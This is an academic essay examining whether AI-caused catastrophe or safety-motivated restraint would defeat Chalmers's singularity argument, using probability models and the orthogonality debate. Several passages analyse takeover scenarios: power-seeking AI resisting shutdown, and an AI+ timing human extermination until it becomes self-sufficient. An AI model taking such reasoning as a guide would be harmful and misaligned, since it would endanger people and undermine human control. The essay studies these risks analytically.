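# AI catastrophe and safety-motivated restraint as defeaters of the singularity argument

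## The singularity argument and its "absent defeaters" clause

The singularity argument in the philosophy of artificial intelligence is that once people build machines about as intelligent as humans, machines far more intelligent than any person will follow fairly quickly. Intelligent systems can design other intelligent systems, and better designers produce better designs, so each generation can build a more capable one. The resulting rapid rise is called an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out premise by premise and qualified every line with "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention. Some stem from the dangers of AI itself, because AI systems might cause a catastrophe, or people might stop building them for fear of one.

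### Good's intelligence explosion

The loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone needs to make, and he thought it would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

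B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a human, because it is easier to make a human brain in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He did not defend the factor of two, but the underlying idea that it would be odd for machine intelligence to stop at human level reappears in Chalmers's version of the argument.

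Good was less optimistic than Chalmers's quotation of his most famous sentence suggests. The full sentence adds the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good put the value of an ultraintelligent machine far above that of the economist J. M. Keynes, but he added that the sign of the value was uncertain and allowed that the human race might become redundant. Yet he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. This did not worry him much, since the machine could still improve itself gradually with new equipment. So Good considered both a danger and a refusal to build successors, but he does not seem to have asked how either might affect his forecast.

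### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, works with three grades of system. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. With these labels the argument runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
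2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers names the premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion's "before too long" combines one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he treats as "within centuries" with an extra century or so of slack. These timescales were deliberately cautious by the standards of singularity advocates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he gave better than even odds of seeing it before 2100. A span of centuries also leaves room for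 long delays, so the conclusion would still hold after a twenty-year halt to all AI research.

He supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation that behaves like a human would count as AI. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

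The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thinks that even if the first AI is built with a method that is not extendible, it will help people find one that is.

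The amplification premise is Good's loop, which Chalmers turns into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. AI₁ can then create an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, AI₂ can do the same for AI₃, and enough steps of size δ add up to AI++. The thesis is open to doubt because returns may diminish. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the compounded gains level off at about 21 per cent above the starting point, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural objection, and he replies that small differences in design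 ability tend to make large differences in what gets designed.

### What counts as a defeater

All of this supports conclusions about what people and machines would be *able* to do. The "absent defeaters" clause is needed to conclude that they would actually do it. Chalmers relies on a principle, stated in a footnote, that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it, given sufficient motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. By a defeater he means anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to build intelligent systems. A defeater is situational if the circumstances are unfavourable, as in a disaster or a shortage of resources, and motivational if the builders lack the motivation or someone is motivated to stop them.

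This definition is narrower than "anything that would prevent a singularity", and it has to be. Under the broad definition, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which even someone who believes superintelligence is impossible could accept. Chalmers likewise says that the broad definition would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

If there were a ceiling on intelligence a little above the human level, AI++ would never arrive, but no defeater would have occurred, because nobody would have had an ability that went unused. Instead, the amplification premise would be false. Chalmers classes such a ceiling as a structural obstacle, along with diminishing returns and the possibility that humans are not clever enough to start the loop. He distinguishes these from correlation obstacles, where an ability such as programming skill amplifies itself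 but few of the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems or making peace, increase with it. Neither kind of obstacle is a defeater, so someone who thinks machines cannot get that clever is rejecting the argument, whereas someone who thinks a war or a ban will come first can accept all of it.

Chalmers acknowledges one unclear case. A shortage of energy might stop people from using an ability they have, or it might mean that they never had it. He thinks the choice between these readings matters little, and that seems right for questions about AI risk.

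The argument's premises do not make AI++ likely, because the conclusion that "there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters" could be true even if a defeater were almost certain and AI++ therefore very improbable. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in his commentary on the paper, however, summarised it as holding that AI++ is likely but not quite inevitable, since there could be defeaters such as natural disasters or a lack of motivation. Prinz also suggested that humanity might destroy itself by disease, environmental damage or weapons before any singularity. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered "perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

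That is a fair defence of the argument, but it means that two claims need separate names. The *singularity conclusion* is the conditional claim that Chalmers defends. An *unconditional forecast* is the probability that AI++ will arrive by some date, taking every possible defeater into account. To get from the first to the second, one must estimate how likely the defeaters are, and Chalmers does not try. He says only that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude them, though one might argue about their likelihood on other grounds.

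### Where AI risk enters the list

A defeater at any of the three steps can stop the sequence. Before AI, the builders are human. A world war or a nanotechnological "grey goo" accident might end technological progress, or people might decide not to continue. Between AI and AI+, all of this remains possible, and human-level artificial systems could also do damage. By the step from AI+ to AI++, the builders may be machines, and Chalmers notes that they might be disinclined to create successors or might prevent others from doing so.

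Chalmers raises the dangers of AI at two points in his list of defeaters. One is among the situational defeaters, where he mentions global war and grey goo, then allows in a single sentence that AI systems could cause such a disaster. In context, that means a disaster that stops technological progress entirely, which is a demanding standard.

When Chalmers first introduces defeaters, he mentions, besides nuclear war, that "we (or our successors)" might come to see a singularity as undesirable and block the research leading to it. He later discusses this as active prevention, by legal, financial or military means, and doubts that it could succeed indefinitely. A discussion at the West Point military academy left him thinking that governments might not even try. He separates active prevention from disinclination, where the would-be builders don't want to build. Restraint out of fear can take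 either form. It is disinclination when a laboratory's staff abandon a project because they find it too dangerous, and active prevention when a government closes the laboratory. People might also be disinclined for reasons other than fear, such as expense or loss of interest.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, and he repeats in his closing section that the main obstacles to a singularity are probably "obstacles of motivation rather than obstacles of capacity". He offers little argument for this ranking beyond some reasons to think that resources will not run out early. He finds it far from obvious that there will be a defeater, which is why he takes the singularity seriously.

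### The risk conclusion

The case for danger concludes that advanced AI, if built, is likely enough to cause a catastrophe to justify serious precaution. Chalmers accepts an important part of this. He writes that if there is ever a powerful AI+ or AI++ with the wrong values, we can expect disaster, at least by the standard of human values. Humans cannot expect to survive in the long run even if the system is not hostile but values scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence.

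Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review a fuller version in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*. Having resources and avoiding being switched off help with a wide range of goals, so goal-directed AI systems may well seek power. Highly capable systems might gain it in conflict with humans who want the same resources. Developers might build such systems anyway, because they doubt the danger, because they are racing competitors, or because the systems look safe until deployed. The singularity supports the claim about capability, since an intelligence explosion is one reason to expect systems able to take power if they seek it. Bales and colleagues report little consensus about how likely any of this is. Some pessimists treat extinction as the default outcome. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent, and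 other writers doubt that the risk is even that high. The conclusion about risk does not depend on the pessimists being right, since a modest chance of a very large disaster can be reason enough for precaution.

People worry about superintelligence partly because they think it may well arrive, and the singularity argument is a main reason for thinking so. But Chalmers's list of things that would keep AI++ from arriving includes both catastrophes and decisions to stop. If advanced AI is as dangerous as these people fear, AI systems on the way to AI++ are more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether or not anyone sees it coming. And if enough people come to believe in the danger, they are more likely to decide to stop, whether or not they are right. A good argument that superintelligence would be dangerous therefore looks like a reason to expect that it will never arrive, and so to doubt that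 anyone will ever face the danger.

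## Whether the risk conclusion undercuts the singularity conclusion

Someone can accept both the singularity conclusion and the risk conclusion, although the danger does lower the unconditional forecast of superintelligence, possibly by a lot. The suspicion that the case for danger undermines the case for superintelligence can mean that the two conclusions contradict each other, that the danger makes superintelligence less likely, that the feared catastrophe might itself prevent superintelligence, or that the warning loses its basis once superintelligence looks unlikely.

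### Contradiction

The two conclusions do not contradict each other, because the singularity conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters. If someone says that a kettle will boil within five minutes unless somebody switches it off, switching it off does not prove them wrong. The risk conclusion gives at most a reason to expect that somebody will try to prevent a singularity.

Chalmers first writes the argument without the "absent defeaters" clause, concluding that there will be AI++. A permanent ban on AI research would make that conclusion false, but not the version with the clause.

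The singularity conclusion is the conditional "if there is no defeater, there will be AI++". In elementary logic, this conditional is true whenever a defeater occurs. Measuring confidence in the conclusion that way has the absurd result that danger makes it more probable, since every ban would count in its favour. A better measure is the probability of AI++ given that no defeater occurs. Evidence that AI is dangerous does little to change that probability.

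### Catastrophes before and after superintelligence

A catastrophe that AI++ causes cannot have prevented AI++, so it would show that the prediction of superintelligence was correct. Only a catastrophe that happens before AI++ can be a defeater, whatever its date.

Many of the scenarios in the risk literature depend on an intelligence explosion, so they can hardly prevent one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates two routes to human extinction. The first is accident or misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. The paper cites a case in which researchers easily repurposed an AI system for finding therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. This route does not require superintelligence, so a catastrophe could happen at any stage. The second route, which the literature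 discusses more, is that AI systems pursue goals that clash with human interests. Swoboda and colleagues note that people discussing this route usually assume human-level general AI or superintelligence, and that an intelligence explosion is one of the steps in the reasoning.

A system with bad goals might not need to be close to AI++ to do enormous damage. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) defines the existential risk in AI as the hypothetical threat from a system that has both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. This definition doesn't require the system to be AI++. An estimate of the chance of "AI catastrophe" may therefore combine catastrophes that happen before AI++ with those that happen after it. Only the earlier ones can lower the forecast for AI++, and only if they are severe enough to stop people and machines from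 building it.

Restraint works differently, because people can act on a danger before it arrives. Even if only AI++ could cause the catastrophe, fear of AI++ could lead a government to close AI laboratories. A danger that would come too late to prevent superintelligence directly can therefore still make superintelligence less likely, even if the catastrophe never happens.

### How far the forecast falls

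Both effects fit into a simple formula:

P(AI++) = P(AI++ | no defeater) × P(no defeater)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor expresses confidence in the singularity conclusion, and the product is the unconditional forecast.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI++ has a probability of 0.8 if no defeater occurs. Suppose also that an early AI-caused catastrophe has a probability of 0.10, safety-motivated restraint 0.20, and all other defeaters together, such as nuclear war or a shortage of resources, 0.05. These add up to 0.35, so the probability that no defeater occurs is 0.65, and the forecast for AI++ is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Someone can therefore be 80 per cent confident in Chalmers's conclusion and still think AI++ is only slightly more likely than not.

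The formula simplifies in at least three ways. First, it assumes that AI++ never arrives within the period once a defeater has occurred, but a ban might collapse. If half of the restraint in the example gave way early enough for AI++ to arrive with the usual probability of 0.8, the forecast would rise by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, to 0.60. It therefore matters whether restraint prevents AI++ or only delays it.

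Adding the three probabilities also assumes that the defeaters are exclusive, though a war and a ban could both happen. One can avoid counting such a case twice by counting only the defeater that comes first. If the three probabilities instead described independent events, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.68, and the forecast would be about 0.55. (Published estimates are harder to combine than invented ones, because forecasters may already have allowed for some of the defeaters.)

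Holding the 0.8 fixed while the other numbers vary seems to be the hardest simplification to repair. If AI is easier to build than expected, the probability of AI++ given no defeaters rises, but the probability of an early catastrophe may rise too, since powerful systems could spread before anyone learns to control them.

### Why doubling the danger barely changes the total

Suppose that AI++, if it arrives, has a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of a later catastrophe is then 0.52 × 0.3 = 0.156. If new evidence convinces everyone that the danger is twice as great, and nobody changes course, that probability doubles to 0.312. But people might react. Suppose the probability of restraint rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

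| | Original danger | Doubled danger, no reaction | Doubled danger, more restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, given AI++ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Early AI-caused catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Restraint | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Other defeaters | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No defeater | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| AI++ arrives | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Later catastrophe | 0.156 | 0.312 | 0.168 |

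With more restraint, the forecast for AI++ falls to 0.28 and the probability of a later catastrophe is 0.168, hardly more than before. This is because the chance of catastrophe given AI++ has doubled, but it is multiplied by a chance of AI++ that has fallen to a little over half of what it was. The two changes would cancel exactly if restraint rose to 0.525. If restraint rose further, learning that AI is more dangerous would lower the probability of a later catastrophe.

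The near-cancellation depends on the example's numbers and has no general explanation. Suppose the probability of restraint is always 0.1 less than the chance of catastrophe given AI++, as it is in both of the example's cases. The probability of a later catastrophe then peaks at about 0.18, when the chance of catastrophe given AI++ is a little under one half. When that chance is 0.9, the probability of a later catastrophe is below 0.04, because almost nobody lets the project continue. The example's two cases have nearly the same probability of a later catastrophe because they lie on either side of the peak. On these assumptions, the worst technology is moderately dangerous, enough to cause a lot of harm but not enough to frighten people into giving it up. Real people may react much less, or react to the wrong evidence.

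The example also keeps the probability of an early catastrophe at 0.10, which is optimistic, because whatever makes AI++ more dangerous might well make earlier systems more dangerous too. If that probability also doubles, to 0.20, while restraint is at 0.50, only 0.25 remains for the case without defeaters. The probability of AI++ is then 0.20, and that of a later catastrophe is 0.12. But the combined probability of early and later AI catastrophes is now 0.32, up from 0.256 at the start. A falling forecast for superintelligence is therefore not necessarily good news, since part of the fall may come from earlier disasters.

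### Whether the risk conclusion loses its support

Even if the danger makes AI++ improbable, the case for danger keeps its support, because the risk conclusion is also a conditional. It concerns what advanced AI would be likely to do if anyone built it. In the example, its strength is the 0.3 or the 0.6, and neither depends on the forecast that superintelligence will arrive.

What the lower forecast does reduce is the probability that anyone will actually face the catastrophe, and some versions of the risk argument depend on that probability. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument like this:

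1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The opening premise, called the "singularity claim", differs from Chalmers's conclusion. It includes the loss of human control, and it is an unconditional forecast, though a modest one because it claims only a "realistic prospect". If restraint became practically certain, superintelligence would no longer be a realistic prospect and this version of the argument would fail, though building superintelligence would still be dangerous.

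It would take a great deal of restraint to get that far. AI++ is still a realistic prospect at 0.28, and much lower numbers may be enough to justify concern. In his reply to commentators Chalmers suggests that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would be a good reason for at least a hundred people to think hard about it. A low forecast that depends on restraint is also a poor reason for giving up the restraint. If people in the example took comfort from the 0.28 and dropped all restraint, AI++ would have a probability of 0.68 and a later catastrophe would have a probability of about 0.41. (Forecasts that change behaviour in this way raise problems of their own.)

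### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument has a different internal conflict, which does not involve defeaters. They accept both premises under suitable interpretations, but object that "intelligence" changes meaning from one premise to the other, so the conclusion does not follow. Swoboda and colleagues single out Müller and Cannon's paper as one of the few scholarly attempts to develop a case against existential risk from AI.

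They argue that "intelligence" in the singularity claim means *general* intelligence, the kind that humans have, only more of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His "orthogonality thesis" says that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, but there he means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. A chess program can get better at winning without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

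Müller and Cannon consider whether the argument can be repaired by using either meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. They first take intelligence to be general. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. A system far better than humans in virtually every domain should also be able to reflect on and revise its goals, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe that it would keep its original ones.

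If intelligence is instrumental in both premises, the orthogonality thesis stands but the danger is hard to explain. Game-playing programs that beat every human already exist, and they threaten no one because they consider only moves in the game. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that realizes more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help it win more games. It might even conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to win. To reach these conclusions, the computer must consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to widen the "frame" of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

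They ask why a system that can widen the frame this far would stop before considering whether its goal is a good one. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a much improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual story, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or even that it should rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it apparently cannot think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They write that the line between what it can and cannot think "seems to be arbitrary".

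Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence would have nothing to find out by reflecting. They object that human extinction would then be a "risk" only relative to some people's ethics, and that those who warn of AI risk have neither stated nor defended such an assumption. The other is that a system might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it. The argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis, but it would need an account of how moral insight can fail to motivate, and of whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous.

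### Replies to Müller and Cannon

In the most detailed reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but doubts that this would usually lead it to change them. For example, a system whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard would still be the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

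The exceptions tend to be cases in which adopting a new goal serves the current one. For example, if a more powerful AI system threatened to destroy all paperclips unless a paperclip maximiser adopted a new goal, and offered to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did, the maximiser would comply.

Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ example by separating two senses in which a thought might be "accessible" to a system. The system might be able to consider the thought, or to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that humans can, including the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing that claim. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false for AlphaGo+++. On this account, the system considers the ethical thought and correctly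 rejects it, rather than overlooking it.

That answer defines value by the system's own goal, which is close to the relativism that Müller and Cannon discuss. Häggström recognizes this difficulty and considers what would follow if morality were objective. A superintelligence would change course only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could also discover that morality and anyone who discovered it would have to act on it. He calls these three assumptions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that if they are all true, most of his reply fails and his appeal to fixed final goals is partly circular. Human survival would still not be guaranteed. If the only objective good were pleasure, for example, a superintelligence might be morally required to replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

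The Tall Order resembles the view, which Chalmers associates with Immanuel Kant, that a fully rational being is also fully moral. On this view, if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a morality explosion. Chalmers is not certain, but he leans towards David Hume's opposing view that a perfectly rational system can have any values at all. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) rejects two familiar arguments that a superintelligence would be moral. He argues that people who say moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other misconstrue the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, and that people who appeal to a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation misunderstand what that link implies. He adds that current AI research gives further reasons to think a superintelligence could have bad goals.

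Another, simpler reply does not require a theory of ethics. Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any transformative self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals go together often enough in humans, they may do so in machines too. This seems to me the weakest point in Müller and Cannon's case.

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that any level of intelligence *can* go with any goals, so some people revising their goals does not refute it. To show that superintelligence is safe, one would have to show that reflection reliably leads to goals that are safe for humans, and human history does not suggest that it does.

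The same point limits what the orthogonality thesis can prove. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI commit a different equivocation. According to the essay, they defend the modest claim that an intelligent system could in theory lack good motives, then treat it as showing that hostile AI is likely. Supporting a figure such as 0.3 takes more than a theoretical possibility; it requires evidence about the goals that developers are likely to produce in practice.

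Both arguments can also be stated without the disputed word "intelligence". Chalmers restates the singularity argument using a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and other capacities that grow along with it. Bales and colleagues likewise say that the risk argument doesn't need a unified notion of general intelligence, but does need systems that are very good at tasks useful for gaining power. They suggest "supercapability" as a better name for this. These versions avoid the charge of equivocation, but they leave open the factual question of whether systems that become very good at planning, persuasion and weapons design also come to question their goals and act on what they conclude.

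Häggström recommends giving the Tall Order a probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk without removing it. Someone who gave it a probability of 0.25, and thought that it would make superintelligence safe, would cut the example's 0.3 to 0.225. Müller and Cannon would cut it much further, though they accept that they may be wrong and that the risk deserves investigation. They would have less reason to change the 0.10 for an early catastrophe, because they agree that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. If their argument persuaded everyone to drop restraint, the forecast for AI++ in the original example would rise from 0.52 to 0.68.

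## When an AI-caused catastrophe stops the path to superintelligence

A catastrophe caused by AI prevents superintelligence only if it happens before AI++ exists, destroys something that further AI progress depends on, and does damage that nobody repairs for a very long time. Many feared AI disasters would not meet all three conditions. Even human extinction might not, because in Chalmers's argument machines can build AI++, and they might continue without people. The 0.10 chance of an early AI-caused catastrophe in the earlier example therefore covers only catastrophes that meet all three conditions.

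### Timing, target and permanence

A scenario counts as an AI-caused defeater only if it meets three conditions. A system less capable than AI++ must cause a disaster or help people cause one. The disaster must destroy something AI development needs. Development must then fail to recover within the period the argument covers.

The disaster has to come before AI++, but the system that causes it can be quite primitive. A program far below human-level intelligence could start a nuclear war by mistaking a flock of birds for a missile attack.

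The target has to be something that AI development cannot do without. This could be researchers, chips, the plants that make chips, electricity or, once AI systems do much of the research, the AI systems themselves. Destroying every chip plant would not stop progress at once, because developers could still improve software on their existing chips. Losing the people who run the plants might be worse than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss a similar case in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists have unwritten knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine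 from failing.

Decades may not be long enough for the permanence test, since Chalmers gives the equivalence premise "centuries". Suppose people would otherwise have built human-level AI in 2060, and a disaster costs them a hundred years. AI then arrives in 2160, and the premise is still true. If the same hundred years fall between AI and AI+, the extension premise fails, because "soon after" means within decades. But the conclusion can survive even then. If AI arrives in 2060, AI+ in 2160 and AI++ in 2180, superintelligence has still arrived within centuries. To defeat the conclusion, a disaster has to set AI back by several centuries or end its development for good. (A forecaster asked about AI++ by 2050 has to take much shorter interruptions into account.)

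### Existential catastrophes that are not defeaters

Assessments of AI risk don't usually measure whether a catastrophe would stop the path to superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose all meaningful influence over the future. They point out that a war or a financial collapse does not automatically lead to any of these, because people live in many places and circumstances and some may adapt. Anyone arguing that AI will cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence for one stage of a disaster is not evidence for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of the three outcomes and note that many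 of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

Permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe on their definition, but it need not slow AI development. Conversely, a collapse could be a defeater without being an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a civilisation can recover without rebuilding today's technologies, and survivors might build a stable society that never made advanced chips again. A published probability of "existential catastrophe from AI" could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of an AI-caused defeater, so one cannot use it as that probability.

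### Why human extinction is not enough

Suppose every human dies in the year after people build the first AI+. If the AI+ still has computers and electricity, and its goals include building a more capable successor, the argument still leads to AI++. Human extinction is a defeater here only if the machines cannot continue without people.

At present, AI systems could not keep themselves running without humans. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone for forecasters in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, meaning a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. To stay switched on, the systems would have to operate robots that repair power stations and data centres. They could make more copies for a while by making their software more efficient. After that they would need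 to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods they would have to cope with scarce materials, pollution from their own industry and rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra notes that developers might build a system that could run all of this but still leave people to build and maintain power stations. If those people died, the system might be unable to deploy robots in time to keep the grid running.

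However, reaching AI++ may require much less than indefinite self-sufficiency. Chalmers notes that some people would expect the step from AI+ to AI++ to take only days. If an AI+ could get there in a month by improving software on its existing chips, it would need only a month of electricity. If it needed thirty years, it would have to replace worn-out parts and eventually the chips themselves. Once an intelligence explosion has begun, killing the humans is therefore less likely to stop it if it is fast.

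AI's dependence on people also affects which kinds of extinction are likely. An essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI system which killed the people who run power grids and make chips would destroy what sustains it. It could not be confident of replacing those people unless it had first tested every part of the supply chain. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would not survive either.

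If they are right, a competent AI+ that wanted humans out of the way would wait until it no longer needed them, so their extinction would come too late to stop AI progress. An accident, or a person using AI to design a pathogen, could cause a catastrophe while AI progress still depended on humans. Accidents and human misuse are therefore better candidates for a defeater than deliberate extermination by a competent AI+.

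A competent system might still kill everyone before it could maintain itself without people, because waiting would also be dangerous if it expected people to shut it down or build a rival with different goals. It would only need good reason to think that it could build chip plants before its existing chips wore out. Power stations might also need less fuel, since people would no longer be using electricity. A system that misjudged any of this could kill everyone and then fail to keep itself running, which would be a defeater of the singularity argument.

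### When AI systems could do without people

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because they have poor "brains", which AI research is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have very fine touch and control, and a human body can work for decades. A robot isn't much use if its elbow motor wears out in a week. Lee also expects progress in the physical world to be slow even when the technology works. Six years before the debate, he reported on small delivery robots that drove along pavements at four miles an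 hour and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere.

If production of humanoid robots started at the 10,000 a year that Cotra mentions and doubled every year, it would reach about 10 million a year after a decade. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, so that would be roughly the right scale, but only if the robots last. Lee also argues that the remaining human jobs are scattered, so a supply chain that uses a mine in Chile needs a person or a machine at that mine. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and keep hiring people for the rest.

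Cotra responds to Lee's point about unwritten knowledge that companies will try to train AI systems to do what specialists in chip plants do, because it is profitable. She adds that more capable systems might work things out from textbooks and by trial and error anyway. She also mentions a route that avoids humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work to create tiny self-replicating machines. That route can be set aside here because, if finding it requires superintelligence, AI++ has already arrived and no later disaster can prevent it.

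AI could become self-sufficient before or after it surpasses human intelligence. Yamakawa (2024) expects AI to surpass human intelligence within a decade, but treats a system's ability to maintain itself physically as fundamentally different from its intellectual abilities. His analysis, which used a language model, suggested that AI systems might gain this ability sooner if they operated in space. Companies have plans to put AI computing there. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports that in June 2026 SpaceX presented a data-centre satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing, ahead of an application for up to a million of them. Ivliev treats these plans as commercial ambitions rather than proven engineering. Such satellites would not need a power grid, but they would depend on Earth for replacements until somebody could make chips elsewhere.

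Human extinction is a more effective defeater on Lee's forecast than on Cotra's. If AI self-sufficiency is fifty years away and AI++ needs new hardware, a plague that killed everyone thirty years from now would stop both humans and AI systems from building AI++. If Cotra is right, AI systems might be able to continue the work after the same plague.

### War, pandemic, loss of control and takeover

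A nuclear war that AI starts or worsens could easily come before superintelligence. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that competing groups would probably turn AI into a weapon before it became superintelligent. Because AI systems make decisions so quickly, they could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended, and if they were part of defence decision-making, the result could be a global nuclear war. Such a war could also destroy the means of building superintelligence, since it would kill specialists and destroy power stations, chip plants and data centres together. Garrett thinks it could end both biological and artificial civilisation.

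A nuclear war seems more likely to delay AI++ by a century than to prevent it for good. If survivors kept some libraries and machinery, they would at least know that computers and AI were possible, and they would have centuries to rebuild. But they might lack the people, trade and stable institutions that advanced chip-making requires.

An engineered pandemic kills people but leaves equipment intact. If it killed everyone before AI systems could sustain themselves, AI progress would probably stop as the power failed and the chips wore out. Once AI systems could sustain themselves, the same pandemic might not even slow progress. A less deadly pandemic would leave survivors with intact chip plants but perhaps too few people who knew how to run them, much as in Lee's thought experiment.

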